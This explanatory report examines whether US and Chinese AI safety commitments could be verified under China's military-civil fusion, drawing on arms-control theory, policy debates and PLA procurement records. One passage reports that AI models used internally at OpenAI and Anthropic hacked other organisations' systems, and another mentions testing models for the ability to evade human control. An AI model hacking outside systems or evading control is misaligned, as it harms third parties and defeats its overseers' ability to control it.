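# Can international AI safety commitments be verified when civilian and military AI are fused?

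## What the commitments are, what military-civil fusion is, and what it means to verify

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and the armed forces of both countries want to use them. Governments and companies have begun to make promises about AI, such as to keep people in charge of certain decisions or to test a model before releasing it. Researchers have also proposed treaties under which states would declare, or give up, the largest training runs.

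An AI safety commitment is useful to a rival state if the rival has reason to expect the other side to keep it, or can find out when it is broken. China's policy of military-civil fusion complicates both, because it joins the civilian and defence sectors so that each can use the other's technology, people and facilities. A laboratory that signs a safety promise may also work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, so outsiders have to ask whether the promise covers the military work and whether anyone abroad could tell. Chinese officials can ask the United States the same questions, because its armed forces also buy AI from civilian laboratories.

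### Military-civil fusion

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration". Deng encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, to help the civilian economy and make the arms makers more efficient. At first the priority was the civilian economy, which Mao's policies had devastated, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*.

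The newer term dates from 2007, when President Hu Jintao told the Communist Party's 17th Congress that China should take a path of military-civil fusion "with Chinese characteristics". *China’s Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change as a move from combining the civilian and military sectors in defence technology to coordinating them in all areas. It also reports that the five-year plan for 2011 to 2015 used the term four times and the plan for 2016 to 2020 ten times.

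Most of that rise came under Xi Jinping. In March 2015 he announced that fusion would become a national strategy, and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later (NDU Press, 2019). In 2017 the Party set up a central commission for fusion with Xi as its first director, and the provinces set up their own. In practical terms, according to McFaul and colleagues, fusion aims to let the PLA draw on civilian technology through closer ties between the sectors, and to let civilian firms compete with the old state-owned suppliers through more open military procurement. The stated goal is an "integrated national strategic system", in which civilian and military planning serve the same ends.

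The term then began to disappear. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in *The Diplomat*, puts Xi's last public use of it in 2019 and finds no mention in the outlines of the five-year plans issued in 2021 and 2026. The article argues that Beijing carried on with fusion but hid it, because American officials had made it a reason for visa and investment restrictions. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons for the decline are unclear, though they see the same goals for the defence sector as before.

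The evidence that the fusion strategy continues is fairly good. The Party kept the strategy in its charter when it revised the charter in 2022, and several provincial commissions still exist. A Qingdao laboratory founded by a civilian institute and the navy's submarine academy dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued its undersea warfare research. The evidence is weaker for an unpublished national fusion plan, whose existence *The Diplomat*'s article infers from a reference to a provincial plan in an appendix to a Guangdong document.

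Official texts now tend to use the term "integration". In the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Party's October 2025 proposal for the current five-year plan calls for stronger "integrated national strategic systems and strategic capabilities" and for military and civilian standards that work together. The final plan has a chapter on the same theme, which Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* treats as the plan's section on military-civil fusion. MP-IDSA's *China Pursues ‘National Strategic Integration’ for its Centenary Goals*, from an Indian defence institute, calls the integrated system the successor to fusion. It seems safest to treat fusion as a current policy under another name. Procurement records are better evidence than plans and speeches of how much a particular Chinese laboratory does for the PLA.

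Fusion is also a narrower idea than AI having both civilian and military uses. A model that summarises contracts can also summarise intelligence reports, whatever policy its government follows. Kot (2025) draws this distinction in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, which examines distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Kot argues that the difficulty of telling them apart comes partly from the technology and partly from the country that has it, depending on how far private firms must give way to the state and how closely civilian and military industry are interwoven.

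The technical difficulty would remain even if China abolished fusion, and American AI presents it too. Fusion adds a difference of degree on Kot's other two measures. Kot warns that his study rests on a single case and risks drawing too sharp a line between American free markets and Chinese state capitalism.

### Three kinds of commitment

Commitments on AI differ a good deal in what an outsider would have to see in order to check them.

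Some commitments are statements between governments. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Verifying this means checking that no AI system in either country's nuclear command can order a launch. The evidence is in software and procedures that both states keep among their most closely guarded secrets.

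In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments that includes testing their models for risks. An outsider would want to know that each company ran the tests, and ran them on the model it went on to release. This is relatively easy to verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that outsiders can verify compliance with testing protocols now or in the near future, although present methods cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings. But if a commitment covers only public releases, it does not apply to a version that the company adapts for an army, and a rival could learn nothing about that version from the company's compliance.

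The United States and China have not yet agreed to limits on training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement between them that sets a FLOP threshold, a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Neither country could carry out a run above the threshold on the chips covered by the agreement unless it declared the run in advance and allowed monitoring. Daley calls the case deliberately demanding, although it would let both countries keep building stronger models, with each getting some warning of what the other was doing.

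Verifiers have to establish that no undeclared training run above the threshold has taken place. This is harder than establishing a company's testing record, because a company can produce the results of tests it ran, but a state has no comparable document for a training run it did not carry out. The state therefore has to account for its compute, meaning the chips and data centres it could have used for such a run.

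### Verification and monitoring

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Monitoring is the part of that process that collects information. Monitoring can succeed without settling whether a state has complied, because governments can look at the same satellite picture and disagree about whether it shows a breach.

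A state can do some monitoring alone, using satellites, listening posts and similar tools that arms controllers call "national technical means". Other monitoring needs the other side's cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes how nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow combined the two. Each side gathered most of the information it needed on its own. From the 1980s the treaties also required them to exchange data, notify each other of certain activities and admit inspectors to confirm the data on site. Under managed access, the host and inspectors agree in advance on limits to what inspectors can see, so that the host can protect secrets unrelated to the agreement.

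Verifying AI commitments depends more on cooperation than on what a state can observe by itself. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and give some idea of its power supply, but they cannot show what the chips are calculating. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state's own monitoring is of limited use for checking rules about computation, and that the state being checked would have to help prove its compliance.

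No monitoring catches every violation, so governments have to decide how much is enough. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has in the past called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. This standard allows for some small breaches, but governments can disagree about which breaches are small. Daley recalls the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number was derived from seismology. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept.

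Inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance usually reveal other things as well. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* and regard it as the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement must allow enough access to expose cheating but not so much that the monitoring state gains a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

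Between the world wars, for example, France wanted inspections under any general limit on arms, because without them it could not be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted because it feared inspectors would discover how weak its own forces were. The powers did limit the building of large warships, which they could check through espionage without admitting inspectors.

### Credible and verifiable

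A commitment is credible if there is reason to expect the party to keep it, and verifiable if others would detect a breach. Verification often makes a commitment more credible, since a state that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating, but a commitment can have either property without the other.

Coe and Vaynman's model makes the relation exact. One state might arm in secret while another watches it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed at once, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Let *G* be what the arming state gains from success, compared with being caught and punished, and let *S* be the total value that the deal saves the two sides, which is also the most the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. With δ as the discount on future benefits, a deal without inspections can hold only if

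δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance of losing it. A cheater can lose the reward by being caught or by succeeding, because in the model everyone learns of a successful attempt.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Take λ as 0.1, *k* as 1 and *S* as 10, and treat δ as roughly 1.

| Gain from successful cheating (*G*) | Detection needed for the deal to hold |
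|---|---|
| 15 | None |
| 30 | About an 11% chance each period |
| 120 | Even certain detection is not enough |

The promise is credible when the gain from breaking it is 15, even though nobody can verify it, but it would fail at a gain of 120 even though the other side would see every breach.

The statement on nuclear weapons probably belongs near the top of the table. Outsiders cannot inspect compliance with it, but neither government has an obvious reason to let software launch its missiles. A limit on training could fall anywhere in the table. Daley points out that if a large enough lead in frontier AI gave lasting and decisive superiority, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

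Military-civil fusion can raise the gain from cheating, because civilian advances reach the military sooner. It also puts military secrets inside civilian buildings, which makes inspection riskier for the host. Close ties between American laboratories and the Pentagon can have the same two effects.

### A data centre with a night shift

Suppose a Chinese cloud company runs a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. It trains a commercial model on them by day, and the PLA uses the same chips at night. The example works equally well with an American company and the Pentagon. Satellites can photograph the building and its power lines, and thermal images may show that the site is busy around the clock, but neither shows who is using the chips.

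The night shift's importance depends on the promise. If the company has promised only to test its commercial model before release, an auditor could check just the daytime work. If the promise involves a FLOP threshold, computation done at night counts too. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole site does about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in twelve hours. The night shift alone would pass a threshold of 10²⁶ in 58 nights, so a monitor who saw only the daytime records could miss an entire frontier training run.

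The monitor therefore needs to know something about the army's work. Counting operations is not enough, because running a finished model also uses operations, and a limit on training does not forbid it. To distinguish training from running a model, the monitor might ask how the chips are connected, how heavily they are used and what traffic passes between them. According to Daley, such data could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities support national-security work. Hardware attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about what a chip is or has run, might limit what is disclosed, but Daley considers it unproven that such methods could keep the remaining information from a hostile state.

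The PLA would have reason to refuse access even if it were not breaking any agreement. An operator that keeps the monitor out at night may be hiding an undeclared training run or protecting routine army work that the agreement allows, and the monitor cannot tell which from outside.

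## Four positions on whether Chinese AI commitments can be trusted and checked

In May 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume official talks on AI between the United States and China, which had lapsed after a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. In September, at the White House, they added a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither arrangement includes any means of verification or enforcement, as Lonergan points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

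Analysts disagree about whether firmer commitments could follow. American sceptics of arms control think an AI agreement with China would restrain only the countries that kept it, and they want to deny China chips instead. Some technical researchers believe states could verify limits on AI through the hardware, whatever the American and Chinese militaries use it for. Some policy analysts think such verification is not yet feasible and want the two countries to start by exchanging warnings and safety knowledge. Officials and scholars in China mostly describe a shared danger that American policy makes worse, and want any checks to apply to both countries.

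### The case that Chinese promises restrain nobody

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) put this position most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They believe China wants a world order at odds with the one the United States prefers, and that AI is a means of getting it. They conclude that China will join an AI agreement only as far as it expects to gain an advantage.

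They see two ways this could happen. The first is that "Beijing intends to cheat". In the United States and allied countries, courts enforce treaties, so American companies would mostly obey a limit on AI. In China, the Communist Party decides what the authorities enforce, and it could make sure Chinese companies ignored the same limit. China also trails in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so a rule that slows everyone helps China, especially if China does not really slow down.

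Dodge and Hochberg find the same pattern in the Treaty of Versailles. The other powers knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the will to respond. If that is the right precedent, better monitoring would not help much. They add that a country that keeps a treaty learns less about the weapons it has given up than one that secretly keeps building them.

Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that anyone could monitor an AI agreement. The same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could count. Computing time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity decide who is ahead, and they think none of these can be inspected or capped. According to their footnote, an AI model drafted most of the part of the article that makes this argument, and they themselves wrote the part about cheating.

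Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to act alone and keep advanced chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and expertise from China for as long as it can. They cite estimates that the West will control these inputs for five to ten years, and think ten is achievable only with strict enforcement. They concede that enforcement is now poor. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg see these leaks as a reason to tighten the controls, but an advocate of agreements could cite them as evidence that controls, like agreements, are hard to enforce.

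This argument would apply to any rival without the rule of law, with or without military-civil fusion. Other critics base their case on fusion and on how China is governed. No court, regulator or company in China can hold the party to a limit it has announced. The party has committees inside large companies, the state holds special shares in some of them, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. After the entrepreneur Jack Ma criticised regulators in 2020, he disappeared from public view for months and his company Ant Group had to call off its stock-market flotation. A laboratory that had signed a safety promise would find it very hard to refuse a request from the PLA. On this view, the promise lasts only as long as the party wants it to, and fusion gives the party a constant reason to set it aside.

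An American company has more room to resist. In 2026 Anthropic refused terms that the Pentagon wanted and took the dispute to court. The government stopped using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI soon announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The armed forces still got AI, but foreign governments could follow the dispute in the press.

The institutional argument shows that the party could break a promise and nobody in China could stop it. Concluding that the promise is worthless also requires believing that the party would want to break it and that outsiders would either not find out or do nothing. Dodge and Hochberg believe all of this. The American government seems undecided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S.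 and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Later that month, he and his officials proposed the channel for reporting incidents.

### The case for checking the hardware

Researchers who work on verification mostly accept the sceptics' view of the adversary, at least for the sake of argument. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the American and Chinese governments could each confirm that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement when the likely cheater is a state with ample resources. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty may have to cover that work too. They also assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres, and that better algorithms will keep getting more out of each chip. A scheme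 that works under those assumptions does not require China to act in good faith or to keep its civilian and military computing apart.

The argument for hardware is that chips are physical objects. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a large AI model needs specialised chips, and a state can count those and attach devices to them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, turn this into a form of accounting. An inspecting state would need to establish four things:

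- The computing work that the other state declares really is the work its chips did.
- The models, data and code involved have the properties that the rules require.
- The declared work accounts for all the use of the known data centres.
- There are no large hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips.

If all four hold, no large violation can have taken place. None of the four depends on whether the customer was a bank or the PLA, so an inspector would not need to separate military work from civilian work. But the scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater would attack whichever of the four is easiest to defeat.

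Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways of gathering the evidence. Some use features of the chips or devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers, interviewed staff and spies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods until substantial research has been done. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A whistleblower programme in China would also have to operate inside the political system that the sceptics describe, though the paper does consider how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression.

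Scher and Thiergart think that access can often make up for technology that is not ready. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stayed there, starting as soon as governments let them in. They say they are assuming strong political will, and fusion requires more of it. Harack and colleagues advise governments to avoid putting AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections would cause less alarm. A policy of sharing facilities between the civilian and military sectors conflicts with that advice.

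These researchers do not claim that everything is verifiable. Harack and colleagues estimate what states could check now and what they could check after five years of serious effort:

| Subject of the agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
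| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The last row leaves out much of what worries defence ministries. A drone carries its own computer, and no army wants a rival to examine the software. Baker and colleagues likewise consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and they note that small models may often be enough for narrow military uses. Such an agreement could restrain the PLA's and the Pentagon's use of frontier models while leaving most of their other AI unrestricted.

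The proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) goes furthest of those built on such methods. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, to prevent the premature development of AI far more capable than people. The coalition would use FLOP thresholds to limit training, and governments would track the chips. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. The researchers argue that Beijing would comply because an AI nobody can control would endanger China as much as anyone.

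Some Chinese researchers take verification seriously too. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a team of Chinese and Western researchers, examined how the two countries might turn safety goals into claims that each could check. They discuss oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure monitoring as complementary approaches. They say that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements would need more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

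### The case for exchanging warnings and knowledge first

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gives the fullest argument for a more modest start. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would make its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other did. Each country would make the most important decisions domestically. Talks between them would have the narrower aims of improving safety methods on both sides and letting each see roughly what the other was doing.

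The two sides would warn each other about new threats and share methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading human control. Some of that knowledge could also help build those abilities. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan suggests that Americans would probably want even an adversary to use a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Fusion makes the added capability a greater concern, because a technique that a Chinese civilian laboratory learns may also reach the PLA. Where sharing techniques directly looks too risky, Sheehan would have the experts discuss general approaches to testing instead.

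Sheehan argues that specialists from the two countries should talk even if neither side trusts the other. If Chinese officials said they were testing for some risk, the Americans could not take their word for it. But specialists who talk for long enough can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about a problem. Sheehan would combine this evidence of competence with an analysis of China's interests to judge what Beijing might do. Without such contact, he argues, leaders in both capitals will assume that the other side has abandoned safety to win.

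Sheehan rules out trading safety measures for looser export controls, arguing that a country will implement safety measures badly if it adopts them as a grudging concession. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, agree and want the talks to avoid negotiation altogether. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. They argue that each government had its own reasons for keeping people in charge, and that the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

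People who favour talks differ over how much to attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who hopes for agreed red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both men are asking too much of the next round. The Center for American Progress asks for more than either side has offered, including discussion of slowing the most advanced development. It also suggests that American laboratories publish their research on controlling AI even if Chinese ones do not, because the United States is safer when Chinese models are easier to control. This step would not need verification, since its benefit to the United States would not depend on China reciprocating.

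Talks may also be a useful source of intelligence. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials argued in July that the meetings give Washington some insight into China's advances and the risks and vulnerabilities that worry Beijing.

A willingness to talk may not reveal much about a government's intentions, though. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz recalled that Beijing first gave the Biden administration "the cold shoulder" on AI safety, then gradually realised that there was no major downside to having it on the agenda. If talking has no major downside, a government that intends to cheat will agree to it as readily as one that does not. Sheehan himself acknowledges that the parallel approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

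### The case made in China

For some years, Chinese leaders have endorsed human control of AI and international cooperation on it. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for better measures to prevent loss of control and for a global framework based on consensus. The Chinese readout of the September summit, which Lonergan quotes, affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". A few days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI and said China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

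The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected many such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) to show that China is willing to engage. MIRI is the American organisation whose researchers drafted the treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The statements are consistent over several years, but they are general, and none of those listed accepts foreign inspection of Chinese data centres.

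State media have been more combative. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, set out terms for the coming talks. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says the account often signals official thinking. The post demanded that the two countries jointly distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and that Washington first prove that its own companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Otherwise, according to the post, American "control" would mean China accepting an order that American companies had helped to define.

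Much of this criticism mentions Anthropic. In May the company published a policy paper that advised Washington to take tougher measures to slow Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) objected that Anthropic should have called for cooperation. In People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026), the writer Cui Yige accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation. Anthropic is also known for warning about the dangers of AI, so a Chinese reader has some reason to wonder whether a safety rule would serve to reduce those dangers or to keep China behind.

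Recent events help explain the demand for mutual checks. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked other organisations' systems. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials fear the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws, as a weapon against China. The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese leadership probably worries more about an American laboratory rushing out an uncontrollable model than about a Chinese one doing so. A Chinese negotiator who asks for audits of American laboratories wants much the same assurance that Americans want about Chinese ones.

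The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has already met most of this demand. The government has restricted the release of some American models, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. But the federal framework for reviewing models is secret, so Chinese officials cannot confirm what it requires. Nobody has proposed letting China appoint the auditors.

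Chinese scholars speaking for themselves are more even-handed than the state media. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, finds contradictions on both sides. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls, and Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has published no clear agenda. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao calls the main obstacles political rather than technical. She suggests that the two governments avoid new sanctions just before a meeting and start by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

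Her colleagues are cautious about military matters. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Sun Chenghao writes that openness about nuclear weapons and other strategic forces will be hard to achieve soon, and that problems of verification and trust make the talks harder. He would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and seek cooperation mainly in less sensitive fields. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

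Qi Haotian, in the same collection, treats military AI as a problem that both countries have created. Each sees the other's new systems as pressure and responds by spending more, and he expects neither to give up an advantage voluntarily. He hopes that they might one day achieve "limited two-way transparency" by sharing some testing practices and safety information. This is much less than letting inspectors into data centres, and even Chinese scholars who favour cooperation are not offering the access that Scher and Thiergart would need.

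### Where the positions part

The extent of fusion matters most to the sceptics who base their case on China's institutions. If most of China's leading laboratories work closely with the PLA, a promise by one of them reveals little about the models that matter to a rival. The promise covers more of the danger if few laboratories do, although the party could still change the arrangement later. For the hardware researchers, the extent of fusion affects what inspections would expose and therefore how likely either government is to allow them. Chinese critics would ask how closely American laboratories work with their own military.

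Each group draws on the history of arms control. Dodge and Hochberg conclude from it that dictatorships cheat and democracies fail to respond. Harack and colleagues point to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Lonergan and Qi both cite more modest Cold War precedents, such as hotlines, that did not limit weapons. These examples involve different technologies and kinds of promise, so their relevance depends on how closely AI resembles each one.

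The sources also disagree about conduct. Dodge and Hochberg say that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements and avoided the obligations. MIRI relies on Chinese leaders' statements about AI, which are a different kind of evidence from China's record after signing agreements. The Yuyuantantian post similarly complains that the US government has "repeatedly retreated" from guarding the boundaries of AI safety.

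The disagreement over what monitoring can technically achieve is nearly direct. Dodge and Hochberg hold that nobody can inspect or cap the use of computing power, while Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Who is right depends partly on whether an inspector can learn enough about a declared data centre without learning military secrets, and on whether a state could hide a large number of chips elsewhere.

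Finally, they disagree about whether measures that nobody can verify are worth having. Sheehan thinks such measures provide useful information and can be built on. The Center for American Progress supports talks but thinks proposals for companies to police themselves don't go far enough. Dodge and Hochberg call multilateral AI frameworks a diversion at best and, in reality, a means of attack, because China could use them to obtain technology and slow its rivals.

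## How far Chinese civilian and military AI are fused in practice

The PLA posts notices for many of its smaller purchases online so that companies can bid. Researchers have collected thousands of these notices, which are the best public evidence of where the PLA gets its AI. They show that the PLA buys from a wide range of private companies and universities, and that it asks for models made by several leading Chinese laboratories. They are much weaker evidence of whether the laboratories themselves work for the PLA.

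Civilian and military AI can come together in at least four ways:

- The army downloads a model that its developer has released to everyone.
- A contractor adapts such a model for the army.
- The laboratory that made the model works for the army directly.
- The laboratory and the army use the same chips and data centres.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI all publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the PLA could use them even if each company kept all its safety promises. Direct work for the PLA is a bigger problem, because a company's promises may not cover the military versions of its models. Data centres shared by civilian and military users matter most for commitments to limit training.

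### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues assembled what they believe is the largest published set of PLA award notices for AI. They used keyword searches and language models to identify 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024, with 1,560 winning organisations. They then studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, crediting subsidiaries' awards to their parent organisations where they could, and sorted them by the ownership each reported.

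Of the 338, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, or close to three quarters. Together these companies won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions did. Two thirds of them were less than fifteen years old. But most of the money went to the state-owned companies:

| Type of supplier | Total value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
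| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Among the notices that gave a price, state-owned companies won about 63 per cent of the contract value and apparently private ones about 26 per cent. Eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. Only one company without declared state ownership won at least 20.

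That company, iFlytek Digital, shows how loose the label "private" can be. Its former parent iFlytek, a large speech-recognition and AI company, reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. Another supplier, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Tengden, and two regional governments invested in it. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of these companies almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

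Civilian universities also win military work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won fifteen of the AI contracts and Tsinghua University seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. McFaul and colleagues checked 51 winning universities against a tracker of Chinese universities' defence links kept by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The tracker rated fourteen of them as medium or low risk and did not cover another eight. A foreign university that used the tracker to choose partners could easily have missed these 22 universities' military work.

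Public notices leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most sensitive AI. The notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny share of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. A public contract can also lead to others that the PLA awards by invitation and never advertises. Because the PLA advertises partly to attract new suppliers, the notices may also overstate how much of its AI comes from newcomers.

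McFaul and colleagues do not attribute these results to the fusion policy. The policy may have brought private companies into military work, and 73 of those in the study were founded from 2015 to 2017, when Beijing was promoting fusion heavily. But China's technology industry was also growing quickly then, and companies had commercial reasons to sell to the army. The notices record who won, and the researchers could not tell what would have happened without the policy.

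Some evidence suggests that private and state-owned companies really compete. Private companies won 61 per cent of the contracts for which the notices list them as bidders, and state-owned companies won 63 per cent. However, each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so companies that lost badly do not appear. State-owned companies also remain protected from competition for most major weapons.

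### What the PLA asks for

Requests for bids give more detail than award notices about how the PLA hopes to use AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and concentrated on command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. One PLA unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others wanted software that would predict political events from news reports and other public data.

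Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They did not count the requests by task or technique, because many were too vague or covered several. The documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers would need the team's help to check them.

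The PLA also asks for commercial language models by name. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek in three years of procurement documents. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". Other documents mention drone swarms and propaganda.

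These examples come from a larger study of language models that was still forthcoming in April, and they do not show how many of the systems the PLA received or how well they work. McFaul and Bresnick also observe that, as far as they know, commercial laboratories rather than the Chinese government develop the country's most capable models. This matters more for fusion than any one request, because it means the PLA would have to get frontier AI from the civilian sector even without a fusion policy.

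### How the models reach the army

Contractors do much of the work of turning a public model into a military system. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies had won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that builds its computers mainly around Huawei chips and may work on classified projects. The procurement platform where the documents appeared carries about 25,000 notices a day, so the DeepSeek notices are a very small part of the PLA's purchasing.

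Opinion inside the PLA is divided over DeepSeek. Some researchers at its National University of Defense Technology praise DeepSeek's efficiency and want to use it to interpret radar and satellite data. Others, at an army artillery academy, warn that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small drones and that its V3 model sometimes chooses targets too aggressively. Some also worry that outsiders could manipulate an open model. Cheung and Lau say the PLA's adoption is at an early stage but expect it to grow.

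Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records in October 2025 and found a similar pattern. A dozen PLA tenders from 2025 indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology and could carry out support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour.

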